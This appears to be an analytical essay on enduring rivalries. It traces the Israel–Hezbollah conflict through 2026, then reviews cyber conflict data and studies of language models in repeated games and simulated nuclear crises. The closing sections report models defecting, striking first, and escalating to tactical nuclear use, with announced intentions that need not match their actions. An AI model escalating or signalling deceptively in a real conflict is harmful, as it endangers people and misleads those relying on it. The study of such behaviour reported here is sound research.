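Hezbollah emerged after Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards trained and funded it. Its supporters are mostly Shiite Muslims, who make up roughly a third of Lebanon's population and live mainly in the south, the Bekaa valley and Beirut's southern suburbs. The movement runs schools and hospitals and holds seats in parliament. In 2018 a U.S. Treasury official put Iran's support at about $700 million a year.

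Israel and Hezbollah cannot eliminate each other, but for different reasons. Hezbollah lacks the means. Israel can bomb launchers and kill commanders, but Hezbollah can buy new launchers with Iranian money and recruit new commanders from the communities that support it. Until 2024, Israel also had to consider the damage Hezbollah could do by firing rockets in retaliation.

### The 1996 understanding and the 2006 war

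In April 1996 Israel bombed Lebanon for 16 days to stop Hezbollah's rocket fire on northern Israel. Israel still occupied a strip of southern Lebanon, where Hezbollah was fighting Israeli soldiers. On April 18 Israeli shells killed more than 100 civilians sheltering in a UN compound at Qana. The United States and France then negotiated a written but unsigned understanding.

Under its terms, armed groups in Lebanon would not fire into Israel, and Israel would not fire at civilians or civilian targets in Lebanon. Neither side would launch attacks from populated areas. Both kept a right of self-defense. The terms did not prohibit attacks on soldiers inside the occupied strip, so the war continued there and killed around twenty Israeli soldiers a year.

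A committee of the United States, France, Syria, Lebanon and Israel heard complaints. Hezbollah had no seat, but Syria had a large army in Lebanon and controlled the route for Iranian weapons, so it could guarantee Hezbollah's behavior. Later agreements had no comparable guarantor.

Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon in May 2000. Hezbollah kept its weapons, arguing that Israel still held Lebanese land at the Shebaa Farms, a small area that the UN regards as Syrian. For six years Hezbollah mostly confined its attacks to that area. On July 12, 2006, its fighters crossed the border elsewhere, killed three Israeli soldiers and captured two.

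Hezbollah had captured soldiers in 2000 without starting a war, but this time Israel fought for 34 days. The war killed about 1,100 people in Lebanon and about 160 Israelis. Hassan Nasrallah, Hezbollah's leader, said soon afterwards that he would not have ordered the capture if he had seen even a 1 percent chance of such a war. He had misjudged Israel's limit, which was easy to do because neither side had ever stated it.

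### Unwritten rules, 2006 to 2023

The UN resolution that ended the war demanded that Hezbollah keep its fighters and weapons out of the area between the border and the Litani River, up to about 30 kilometers to the north. Hezbollah stayed there and rearmed. The quiet depended more on habits that each side could observe in the other:

- Israel bombed Hezbollah's weapons shipments in Syria, but seldom struck in Lebanon.
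- Hezbollah usually let the loss of equipment pass, but responded when Israel killed its members.
- When they did exchange fire, both sides mostly aimed at soldiers, fighters or empty land close to the border.

Both sides backed these habits with much larger threats. In 2008 Gadi Eisenkot, head of Israel's northern command, said Israel would use disproportionate force against any village from which it came under fire, as it had against Beirut's southern suburbs in 2006. Nasrallah made similar threats against Israeli cities.

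An exchange in 2019 shows how carefully the two sides could act. On the night of August 24, Israeli aircraft killed two Hezbollah members near Damascus. Hours later two drones came down in Beirut's southern suburbs, and one exploded. Nasrallah blamed Israel and said publicly that Hezbollah would respond. Israel pulled soldiers back from exposed positions along the border and left dummies in some of its vehicles.

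On September 1 Hezbollah fired anti-tank missiles at an Israeli army post and a military vehicle near the border village of Avivim. The missiles hurt nobody, but Israel flew two soldiers in fake bandages to a hospital in Haifa. Hezbollah could believe it had avenged its dead, and it stopped firing. Israel fired about 100 shells into southern Lebanon, also without killing anyone. Israel waited until the shooting ended to reveal that it had suffered no casualties.

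Hezbollah attacked a military target at the border. Israel let the attack appear to succeed, then responded with shelling that killed no one. Both sides needed to be seen to respond, and neither wanted a war. But Hezbollah fired real missiles, and if they had killed a few soldiers, Israel might have been forced to do more.

The rules also allowed Hezbollah's arsenal to grow, from an estimated 15,000 rockets in 2006 to many times that number in 2023. The larger arsenal gave Israel more reason to avoid war in any given year, but also more reason to destroy the arsenal if Israel ever decided that war was coming anyway.

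### A front tied to Gaza

On October 7, 2023, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza. The next day Hezbollah fired at Israeli positions in the Shebaa Farms, the traditional place for a limited attack, and Israel fired back. Hezbollah described its attack as an act of solidarity with the Palestinians. For months most of the fighting stayed within a few kilometers of the border.

Two things had changed, however. Nasrallah had promised to keep firing until the war in Gaza ended, so Hezbollah could no longer end a round of fighting once it had avenged a particular death, as it had in 2019. And Israel had just suffered a surprise attack by an enemy it thought it had deterred. Israel evacuated about 60,000 people from the north, and many refused to return while Hezbollah's fighters remained at the border. Israel was no longer satisfied with the old arrangement, in which both sides lived near each other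 and rarely fired, even if Hezbollah kept to it.

The limits then failed in stages. In January 2024 Israel killed a senior Hamas leader in Beirut's southern suburbs, and Hezbollah responded by firing rockets at a military base. In February Israel struck near Baalbek, about 100 kilometers north of the border. On July 27 a rocket killed 12 children and teenagers in Majdal Shams, a Druze town in the Israeli-held Golan Heights. Israel and the United States blamed Hezbollah, which denied responsibility. Three days later Israel killed Fuad Shukr, Hezbollah's most senior military commander, in Beirut.

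Hezbollah waited until August 25 to launch more than 300 rockets and drones, while about 100 Israeli aircraft bombed its launchers. Both sides then signaled that the round was over, in what looked like a larger version of their 2019 exchange.

But Israel could draw a different lesson from these exchanges, because each time it broke a rule, Hezbollah's response was weaker than its threats had implied. Israel couldn't be sure whether Hezbollah was holding back to prevent a war or was unable to do more, but either way, going further appeared less dangerous than it had before October 2023. Restraint, which had ended the exchange in 2019, may therefore have encouraged escalation in 2024.

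In mid-September Israel's government added the return of its northern residents to its official war aims. On September 17 and 18, pagers and radios that Israel had secretly packed with explosives blew up across Lebanon, killing dozens of people and wounding about 3,000. On September 20 Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah's elite Radwan Force, and on September 23 its air strikes killed more than 550 people, by the Lebanese Health Ministry's count. On September 27 it killed Nasrallah. Israeli troops invaded Lebanon on October 1, and two days later Israel killed Hashem Safieddine, Nasrallah's most likely successor.

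Israel had spent years preparing these attacks, and Hezbollah did not know how thoroughly Israeli intelligence had penetrated it. This fits the theory of private information better than most events in an old rivalry do. After more than forty years, the two sides still had very different expectations of a war, because Israel would have lost its main advantage by revealing it.

### A ceasefire that bound one side

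The ceasefire of November 27, 2024, required Hezbollah to move its forces north of the Litani River, the Lebanese army to replace them, and Israel to withdraw within 60 days. By the time of the ceasefire, the Lebanese Health Ministry had counted almost 4,000 dead since October 2023. Hezbollah had also dropped its demand that the war in Gaza end first.

Israel kept troops at five positions in southern Lebanon and bombed the country almost daily. It said it was enforcing the ceasefire and preventing Hezbollah from rebuilding, and Hezbollah was in fact rebuilding. In the first year of the ceasefire, the strikes killed 331 people, at least 127 of them civilians. In November 2025 Israel killed Haytham Ali Tabatabai, Hezbollah's chief of staff. Hezbollah hardly fired back during the first 15 months of the ceasefire.

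A rule that Hezbollah would avenge its dead had shaped the conflict for nearly two decades, but by 2025 it no longer existed. The new arrangement did Israel little harm, so Israel had little reason to change it. Hezbollah was losing people under the ceasefire and could not stop the losses, so it had less to lose by breaking it.

### The war of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hezbollah's new leader, Naim Qassem, promised to confront the aggression. On March 2, Hezbollah fired several projectiles at a missile defense site south of Haifa. It later said it had acted to end Israel's attacks on Lebanon and that the decision had nothing to do with the war in Iran. Fifteen months of Israeli strikes had given it a motive, but its denial is hard to believe because it attacked within days of Khamenei's death.

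Israel bombed Beirut within hours. It seized positions in southern Lebanon from March 3, began a larger ground operation on March 16 and blew up the main bridges over the Litani. The Lebanese government moved to ban Hezbollah's military activities. Hezbollah stopped firing when the United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April. But Israel said the ceasefire did not cover Lebanon and launched its heaviest air strikes of the war on April 8.

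Israel and Lebanon agreed to a ten-day ceasefire on April 16 and later extended it, but Hezbollah was not a party to it. Israel kept its troops in Lebanon and retained the right to act against imminent threats, and the killing continued. When the two governments announced another agreement in early June, Hezbollah rejected it and demanded a complete Israeli withdrawal, according to WTOP News' *Hezbollah rejects latest ceasefire agreement and demands Israel withdraw from Lebanon* (2026).

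The next attempt was a memorandum between the United States and Iran on June 15, which included a ceasefire in Lebanon. After further deadly exchanges, American and Qatari negotiators arranged a truce between Israel and Hezbollah on June 19 with Iranian help, according to Ben Kimon's *Israel, Hezbollah agree to new ceasefire, US official says* (2026). On June 26 Israel and Lebanon reached a framework agreement. Israel is to withdraw in stages, Lebanon's army is to move in and Hezbollah is to give up its weapons, according to Xinhua's *Israel strikes "dozens" Hezbollah rockets, launchers in S. Lebanon* (2026). Hezbollah rejected this agreement too.

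The Lebanese Health Ministry's count of people killed by Israeli attacks since March 2 gives an idea of how the violence changed. The count was 4,106 on June 21 (Ibrahim, 2026, *Lebanon says Israeli strikes kill 4,100 people since March 2*). By September 7 it had reached 4,381, including 19 people killed in the preceding 24 hours (Berjawi and Abu, 2026, *19 killed, 24 injured in Israeli attacks on Lebanon*). On November 5 it was 4,390, with 12,429 wounded (MTV Lebanon, *MoPH*).

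| Date in 2026 | Killed since March 2 | Average deaths per day since the previous date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 21 | 4,106 | 37 | Ibrahim |
| September 7 | 4,381 | 3.5 | Berjawi and Abu |
| November 5 | 4,390 | 0.15 | MTV Lebanon |

The ministry does not separate fighters from civilians, and it can count deaths late, for example when rescuers find bodies under rubble. Still, the contrast between the two ceasefires is large. The total had passed 2,000 by mid-April, so nearly half of the deaths recorded by June 21 came after the April ceasefire. After the June truce, average daily deaths fell by about 90 percent.

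MTV Lebanon's *كم بلغت حصيلة الضحايا منذ 2 آذار؟* reported on November 5 that the ministry had counted 8,957 killed and 30,665 wounded since October 8, 2023. The fighting that began in March 2026 therefore accounts for almost half of those deaths.

It also drove more than a million people from their homes. By mid-August about 860,000 had returned and about 360,000 remained displaced, according to a UN report carried in Global Issues' *Lebanon* (2026). Returns then slowed a great deal, even though few people were now dying. Libnanews' *Déplacés au Liban* (2026) reports that the International Organization for Migration counted 304,520 displaced people on October 28. The UN refugee agency still put the number at nearly 300,000 on November 20, according to Prensa Latina's *About 300,000 people remain displaced in Lebanon despite ceasefire* (2026).

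### New limits on unequal terms

Since June the conflict has partly resembled that of the 1990s. Israel again occupies part of southern Lebanon, and the few attacks it attributes to Hezbollah have been on its soldiers there. On August 5 a bomb in a booby-trapped building killed two Israeli soldiers. Israel called the bombing a ceasefire violation, told residents of a village to leave and began air strikes, according to Naharnet's *1 killed, 11 wounded in strike on Tebnine* (2026).

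A month later Israel shot down a Hezbollah drone over the occupied area. The drone hurt nobody, but Israel's response killed at least three people and included its first strikes in the western Bekaa in three months (Naharnet, *3 killed, many hurt in airstrikes as Israel says Hezbollah launched drone*, 2026). In 2019 both sides had been able to stop after an attack without casualties, but this time Israel retaliated for the attempt regardless of its result.

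Israel also strikes when it has not been attacked. On November 19 it bombed the entrances of a former missile factory in the Bekaa after Hezbollah members arrived there. It had already hit the site several times during the war and said it wanted to keep the factory from being restored, according to Naharnet's *Israel says struck Hezbollah weapons site in east Lebanon* (2026). On November 26 it reported an air strike aimed at dozens of rockets and launchers at a Radwan Force training camp. Arab News' *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut* (2026) reported two more air strikes in southern Lebanon on November 30.

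The Yeshiva World's *SECURITY WARNING*, relaying a report by Israel's Army Radio, describes American restrictions that prevent Israel from striking several rebuilt sites it has identified. The report is secondhand, but such restrictions would help explain why deaths stayed low while Israel complained of extensive rearmament. If the report is right, American restrictions now provide some of the restraint on Israel that fear of Hezbollah's rockets used to provide.

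### Killing leaders and ending an organization

Israel has killed two Hezbollah leaders. After it killed Abbas al-Musawi in February 1992, the movement quickly chose Nasrallah, who led it for 32 years and made it far stronger. After Israel killed Nasrallah, Hezbollah took a month to choose a successor, partly because Israel had also killed his likely heir. It chose Qassem, who accepted a ceasefire on its behalf that its fighters largely obeyed. Fifteen months after the ceasefire, Hezbollah was able to start another war.

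This resilience was not unusual for an organization its age. Bryan Price, an American scholar who studied 207 terrorist groups, found in 2012 that killing or capturing a leader made a group more likely to end, but that this effect weakened as groups aged and disappeared after about 20 years. Hezbollah was 42 years old in 2024. Groups that survive for 20 years may have been sturdier from the start, so age itself may not be what protects them.

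Hezbollah's recovery since June 2026 has been uneven. Lebanese sources told Reuters that it has rebuilt its drone arsenal with Iranian cash but is struggling to restore its command structure and replace lost fighters, and that some of its small units are isolated (Ynetnews, *Hezbollah rebuilds drone arsenal with Iranian cash*, 2026). Training an experienced commander takes years, much longer than the months needed to buy drones.

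Estimates of the recovery differ widely, and most come from people with an interest in the answer. The Russian-language Israeli news site Israelinfo reported that American sources had told a Saudi television channel that Hezbollah had restored about half of its military capabilities. A Lebanese security source called such claims deliberately exaggerated and said that the movement was only fortifying its remaining defensive positions, according to Naharnet's *Hezbollah rebuilding defensive, not offensive, capabilities* (2026). Nobody has explained what "half" means here. A force with all of its old drones but none of its old commanders might count as half restored even though it could not fight at half its former strength.

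Hezbollah may also be getting harder to destroy. Beeri (2026), in *From a large terror army to a decentralized guerilla threat*, writes that the group has suffered unprecedented damage and is adapting its structure in response. Before 2024 it resembled an army, with headquarters, large depots and a communications network, all of which Israel could find and hit. A looser force offers fewer targets, but it can also do less harm because scattered bands cannot easily coordinate a barrage of thousands of rockets.

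An example with invented numbers shows how losses can weaken an organization without ending it. Suppose a movement recruits 4,000 fighters a year and loses 20 percent of its force to its enemy each year. The force will settle at 20,000, the size at which losses equal recruits. In general, it will settle at *R*/*d*, where *R* is the number of recruits per year and *d* is the fraction lost per year. Doubling the loss rate to 40 percent cuts the force to 10,000. But if the heavier attacks anger enough people to double recruitment, the force stays at 20,000. If the movement's patron stops paying and recruitment falls to 1,000, the original 20 percent loss rate brings the force down to 5,000.

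As long as *R* is above zero, the force never disappears. Hezbollah would be eliminated only if it lost its ability to recruit, pay and organize people, which depends on its institutions and supporters as well as its weapons. Qassem seems to agree. Naharnet's *Qassem vows to continue protests against government decisions* (2026) reports that in a speech on December 5, 2026, he accused the Lebanese government of criminalizing the movement's educational, social and cultural institutions and so helping to erase its existence.

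### Does force wear the movement down?

Israelis who favor repeated force disagree about what it can achieve. The Israeli scholars Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir used the phrase "mowing the grass" for a strategy of periodically attacking enemies that Israel can neither defeat nor satisfy. The enemy is expected to rebuild, so the attacks are meant only to reduce its capabilities and win some years of quiet.

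Cumulative deterrence is a more ambitious idea. Doron Almog, a retired Israeli general, argued in 2004 that each victory in a long conflict makes the enemy's goals a little more modest, until the enemy stops fighting. The usual example is Egypt, which fought Israel in four wars between 1948 and 1973 and then made peace.

If force has a cumulative effect, the quiet periods should get longer, and for thirty years they did. Israel and Hezbollah fought major rounds in 1993, 1996 and 2006, and the gaps between them grew from less than 3 years to 10. The next gap lasted 17 years. The war of 2024 was Israel's greatest success against Hezbollah, but the ceasefire after it lasted only 15 months before Hezbollah attacked again.

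Defenders of cumulative deterrence can answer that Iran's crisis was an unusual shock and that Hezbollah's aims have shrunk. Hezbollah opened a front in 2023 to help Gaza, whereas Qassem now says it is defending its own existence. But an organization may set modest aims because it is weak and raise them once it recovers.

The more modest claim, that force produces periods of quiet, has better support. Nasrallah's regret in 2006 preceded the longest quiet period in the conflict, and Hezbollah barely responded to a year of strikes after 2024. But the quiet after 2006 had other causes too. Hezbollah was fighting in Syria's civil war for much of that time, and Lebanon's economy collapsed in 2019. Hezbollah also expanded its arsenal during the quiet. Zehavi concludes in *The illusion of deterrence* that Israel must set clear red lines against rearmament and respond overwhelmingly to attacks if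 it wants to preserve its gains. That amounts to continually striking Hezbollah to keep it weak, which is roughly what Israel did from November 2024 to March 2026.

### Or does it renew the movement's support?

Hezbollah argues that occupation makes resistance necessary. In November 2026 Qassem said there should be no discussion of disarmament while Israel occupies parts of southern Lebanon, according to Press TV's *Sheikh Qassem* (2026). The Lebanese news site Tayyar reports that he said in the same speech that fighting brings losses but surrender leaves nothing. Some Israelis partly agree with Hezbollah's argument. Ehud Barak, the prime minister who withdrew Israeli troops from Lebanon in 2000, later said that Israel's presence there had created Hezbollah.

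Hezbollah's origins support this view, since it grew out of resistance to Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon. So do Lebanon's local elections of May 2025, when Hezbollah and its allies won easily across the south only months after a devastating war.

After Israel left Lebanon in 2000, Hezbollah kept its weapons and acquired many more, which is evidence against the idea that occupation was its main source of strength. Its current difficulty in replacing fighters also suggests that anger at Israel does not automatically produce recruits, or at least not trained ones.

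War can also turn other Lebanese against Hezbollah. Naharnet's *Senior political source lashes out at Qassem over latest statement* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an unnamed senior politician accused Qassem of continuing adventures that had brought Lebanon only destruction and displacement. Bombardment might therefore strengthen Hezbollah's hold on its own community while isolating it from the rest of the country. Both effects matter for disarmament, because even a government with wide support would have to disarm people in towns that back Hezbollah.

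### Beirut and Tehran

On a third view, disarming Hezbollah depends on the Lebanese state and Iran, so Israel cannot achieve it by bombing or by withdrawing. The framework agreement relies on the Lebanese state, whose army is to take over the south as Israel leaves. In July the army deployed in one village that Israel had handed over.

The parties disagree about who should move first. Israel wants Hezbollah disarmed before Israeli forces give up the territory. Qassem said in November that Hezbollah would discuss even its weapons, but only after Israel withdraws. If Hezbollah disarmed first, it could not make Israel leave, while Israel would have to invade again if it withdrew and Hezbollah kept its weapons. This is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes, and withdrawing in small stages is a sensible way to reduce it, because neither side risks much at any one step.

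The Lebanese government may be unable to keep its part of the bargain even if it wants to. When an earlier government tried to dismantle Hezbollah's private telephone network in May 2008, the movement's fighters seized much of west Beirut within days, and the government gave in.

Lebanon's present government has been seeking Hezbollah's disarmament for nearly two years (Bassam, Abouhassira and Alashray, 2026, *Hezbollah chief vows more protests against Lebanese government*). On December 1, 2026, it referred a case against 13 people accused of smuggling explosives for Hezbollah to a court that handles national security. Four days of protests followed. On December 5, Hezbollah's chief, Qassem, promised more protests but said the group had no intention of clashing with the army. He may have said this because Hezbollah was weak, or because the army was not trying to disarm it by force.

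Iran's influence is easier to see. Hezbollah attacked days after Khamenei's death, stopped when Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April, and stopped again in June after Iran helped arrange a truce. Qassem himself credits the memorandum between Iran and the United States with reducing the violence. Israel's agreements with Lebanon alone reduced it much less. In 2026 Iran came closest to being able to commit Hezbollah to an agreement, as Syria could in 1996.

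But Iran's influence over when Hezbollah fires doesn't show that Iran could make the movement disarm, or would want to. Iran valued Hezbollah's rockets partly as a threat against Israel, and they failed to prevent the attack on Iran in February 2026. Iran might conclude that the investment was wasted, or that it needs a stronger Hezbollah. Iranian cash has paid for new drones, which suggests that Iran wants a stronger Hezbollah.

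The channels for preventing accidents are also disappearing. For years, UN peacekeepers in southern Lebanon carried messages between the two armies, including during crises when Hezbollah wanted to signal that it had finished attacking. In 2025 the Security Council decided to end the peacekeepers' mandate on December 31, 2026.

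## Cyber conflict between rival states, and language models in conflict games

Greece and Turkey, the two Koreas, and Israel and Hezbollah confront each other with soldiers and weapons, mostly over land. AI systems might have neither soldiers nor land, so two other kinds of evidence are more relevant to a rivalry between them. The first is records of hacking between hostile states, which show what rivals do to each other through software, although people choose the targets. The second is experiments with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These show which moves the models choose against an opponent, but only in games.

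Neither the evidence from cyber conflict nor the evidence from conflict games covers two independent AI systems in a lasting rivalry. Hammond, Chan and colleagues wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that groups of interacting advanced AI agents were still relatively rare, and that developers built and tested their systems in isolation.

### What rivals do through software

In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11*, Valeriano and Maness (2014) tried to collect every known cyber incident between rival states. They found 110 incidents, which they grouped into 45 disputes. Only 20 of the 126 pairs of active rivals (16 percent) had any incidents. Most incidents were minor, and Valeriano and Maness concluded that rivals were showing restraint, at a time when many commentators expected cyberwar. Most disputes were between states in the same region, even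 though distance hardly matters in hacking. This suggests that states hack each other over the same quarrels they pursue by other means.

Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* presents version 2.0 of the dataset, which Valeriano, Maness and three colleagues expanded to cover 2000 to 2020. Of its 433 incidents, 61 percent are espionage, 28 percent are simple disruptions, such as knocking a website offline, and 11 percent are more serious attacks that degrade a network. The researchers also rated each incident's severity from 1 (probing a network) to 10 (an attack that directly causes mass death). They rated 115 incidents at 4, a few at 5 or 6, and none higher.

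Hacking rarely made a rival give in. Only 2.8 percent of the incidents in version 2.0 of the dataset led to a concession, compared with 4.5 percent of the 266 incidents in the previous version. Both percentages work out to about 12 concessions, so the 167 additional incidents seem to have led to no further concessions.

Hacking incidents between 2001 and 2011 also generally had no statistically significant effect on how rivals treated each other, according to an analysis on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. The exception was denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails. These attacks worsened relations even though they were mild. This may be because everyone can see when a government website is down, while a government can keep quiet about the theft of its files. A Cato Institute paper on data from 2000 to 2016 found that attacks neither provoked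 nor deterred further attacks.

### Restraint or constant competition

The word "restraint" implies that states could launch more serious attacks but choose not to. *Three Essays on International Cyber Threats*, a doctoral thesis, gives some support to this view. Its results suggest that rivals may avoid such attacks because they fear escalation.

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett offer a different explanation in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). Networks keep states in constant contact, and new weaknesses in software keep appearing. They argue that a state that waits for an attack and then retaliates will therefore fall behind, and that it does better to keep exploiting its rivals' weaknesses while fixing its own. Each intrusion is small, but the gains add up, as when a state steals one weapon design after another. States stay below the level of armed attack because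 they can get much of what they want without risking a war.

Both theories predict mild incidents, so the severity ratings don't favor either one. The theories differ more on how often rivals hack each other and what the rivals gain from it. The large share of espionage fits the theory of constant competition, and so does the rarity of concessions, because a state that has stolen a rival's plans doesn't need the rival to concede anything. The finding that 84 percent of rival pairs had no incidents fits restraint better. A state could also combine constant competition with restraint by spying on its rival every day while refusing to black out its cities.

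A third possibility is that serious attacks are difficult. Cutting off a country's electricity may take months of preparation and still fail. If so, the record would look much as it does now even if no government were holding back. Observers of long wars face the same problem when they infer each side's capabilities from the outcome.

Cyber conflict between states is an imperfect model of rivalry between actors that cannot destroy each other. No state can eliminate another by hacking alone, but states also have missiles, so a government that caused a deadly blackout by hacking would have to consider an armed response, much as nuclear rivals do when they plan a border raid. Data on these conflicts therefore cannot show how two rivals would behave if software were their only weapon.

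Espionage may even help prevent war. Another study in *Three Essays* found that a state that loses information to hackers may respond with a threat or minor military action, but that the theft also makes a bargain more likely because less information remains private. Espionage can reveal a rival's current strength but not whether it will keep a promise in ten years, so this would help with only one of the causes of long conflicts.

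### Incidents that nobody reported

Researchers can count only the incidents that somebody detected, blamed on a state and made public. If each operation had a 20 percent chance of becoming public, two rivals with five operations between them would still have a 33 percent chance of showing none in the data. Many of the 106 pairs without a recorded incident could therefore have been hacking each other, so the 16 percent figure is best read as a minimum.

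Unreported incidents are less likely to change the finding about severity, because spies try to go unnoticed, whereas the victims of a disruptive attack usually know that something has happened, even if they don't know the cause. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant for months before security researchers identified it in 2010. A state may also break into a rival's power grid and leave its access unused until a war. The ratings measure harm already done, so they would miss most of the harm that such access makes possible.

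Incident counts also depend on each dataset's rules for inclusion. Heidelberg University's *Heidelberg Cyber Conflict Dataset (HD-CY.CON)* lists 1,265 incidents from 2000 to 2019, nearly three times as many as version 2.0, partly because it includes non-state attackers and victims. The research project EuRepoC has a version of its dataset organized by pairs of states, which researchers could use to check whether the finding of restraint holds under different rules.

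The Modern War Institute article also acknowledges that version 2.0 may be biased because US agencies, including the Army's Cyber Command, contributed to it. But the researchers say it contains more American operations than earlier collections did.

Unreported incidents thus weaken the claim that most rivals leave each other alone, which is the part of the restraint theory that conflicts most with constant competition. The claim that rivals seldom do severe damage is better supported, at least until 2020, when the data end.

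### One defection in a ten-round game

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, make decisions for simulated nations, and all five tended to escalate early on, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A game simpler than this simulation makes it easier to see how a model responds to its opponent.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) used the prisoner's dilemma, among other games. In each round, both players chose whether to cooperate or defect. Each got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 10 and the other got nothing. The games lasted ten rounds, the players could see every earlier round, and neither could remove the other.

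One opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after the first defection. Akata and colleagues relabeled the options, reversed their order, replaced points with dollars or coins, added cover stories and lengthened the game, and GPT-4 still kept defecting in nearly all of these versions. But when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again.

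GPT-4's behavior looks like a grudge, but it could be exploitation. Against a program that always cooperates, defecting earns 90 points over the last nine rounds and cooperating only 72. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance how the program would play, it defected in every round, including the first. The effect of mentioning mistakes is harder to explain as exploitation, because mentioning them doesn't change the points. Akata and colleagues tested for this effect because earlier research had found that people become more forgiving when they know that others make mistakes.

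GPT-4 is now an old model. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Most of the games also had ten rounds, a known end and a full record of earlier play. No player could eliminate another. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares four of the models.

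| Model | Cooperates after the opponent cooperates | Cooperates after the opponent defects | Cooperates in the tenth and last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Affonso thinks that forgiveness rates of 4 to 9 percent are enough to prevent two players from getting stuck in permanent defection. They might be, but if two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 were both defecting, and each had a 4.5 percent chance per round of trying to cooperate again, it would take about 11 rounds on average before either did. For two copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would take about 125 rounds. The game lasts only ten rounds, which is too short to distinguish a model that forgives slowly from one that never forgives.

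The forgiveness rates also depend on the opponents, which included programs that always defect. A model gains nothing by cooperating with these programs, so a low rate may reflect good play. Affonso tested the nine most advanced models against each program only once per game, and did not test alternative prompt wordings at scale, so the effect of the wording is unknown.

Cooperation also varied widely between versions of the same company's models. It fell from 50.3 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3 percent with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. An opponent that had learned what to expect from one version could badly misjudge its replacement, much as a new leader can revive uncertainty between old rivals.

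### Hundreds of rounds

Enduring rivals remember a long history and have no final round to plan for. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to these conditions. Two or three copies of the same model played one of four games for up to 500 rounds, and no player could remove another. The players knew that each round had a 99 percent chance of leading to another, so they could always expect about 100 more. The researchers varied how many earlier rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

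In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, language models cooperated less as their memory of past rounds got longer. In one of the largest drops, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 92 percent of the time when it could see two rounds and 21 percent when it could see 80. In the other 10 combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 percent or higher at every memory length. Game theorists usually expect memory to help cooperation, because a player can punish defection only if it knows about it, and a little memory did help most models.

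Liu and colleagues attribute the decline in cooperation to what accumulates in the record. A defection disappears after two more rounds if players can see only the last two, but it stays visible for 80 rounds if they can see 80, along with the retaliation that followed. Players increasingly continue the pattern they see. To test this, the researchers kept the long record but replaced its contents with invented cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the length of the record was not the only cause.

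This experiment avoids the selection problem that complicates Hensel's finding about rival states. Liu and colleagues decided how much history each player saw, so differences between the players cannot explain the result.

Liu and colleagues prompted the models to aim for long-term rewards and to think through the history before choosing. The decline was often smaller when the models chose without writing out their reasoning. The researchers then trained one small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. With an 80-round memory, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game.

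All seven models were open and well behind the most capable of 2026, and the researchers ran each setting only three times. They also paired each model with a copy of itself, whereas rivals normally reason differently from each other. Still, the experiment shows that two players can get stuck in mutual defection without hatred, voters or territory, even when both are told to think about the long run.

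### Games that one attack can end

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), by contrast, a single attack ended the game, so the victim could never retaliate. Two copies of the same model (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet or Gemini) chose in each round whether to attack or do nothing. The best outcome for a player was to attack while the opponent did nothing, and the worst was to do nothing while the opponent attacked. Mutual peace was better than mutual attack. The game lasted at most ten rounds, but the players weren't told this.

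An attack ended 52 of the 80 games (65 percent), and only about one of those attacks came after the first round. The players could see their own earlier choices and reasoning, but most attacks came before there were any to see. When Chupilkin told the players that there would be exactly ten rounds, every game ended in an attack. Letting them exchange nonbinding messages lowered the share to 42.5 percent.

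These results fit Powell's account of first-strike advantages and suggest that models behave differently when the opponent cannot retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, almost always cooperated in the first round of Affonso's games. But the two experiments used different models, payoffs and wording, and the word "attack" may itself affect a model's choices. Running Chupilkin's game twice, changing only whether the victim survives and can retaliate, would be a cleaner test.

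Chupilkin found that models differed widely in how often they attacked, but the effects of a known end to the game and of messages went in the same direction in every model. He did not test whether these effects would be as large under other prompts.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of fictional nuclear powers. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

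At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, twice because random accidents in the simulation pushed a model's choice further up the escalation scale. When one side threatened or launched a nuclear strike, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 available actions. The mildest action any model chose, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9 percent of actions taken.

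The game's rules largely explain the absence of concessions, which Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming. The side that chose the more aggressive action took territory from the other in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and territory decided the winner. Fighting wore down both armies, but avoiding those losses earned no points, so, unlike in Fearon's example, no settlement could improve both sides' scores.

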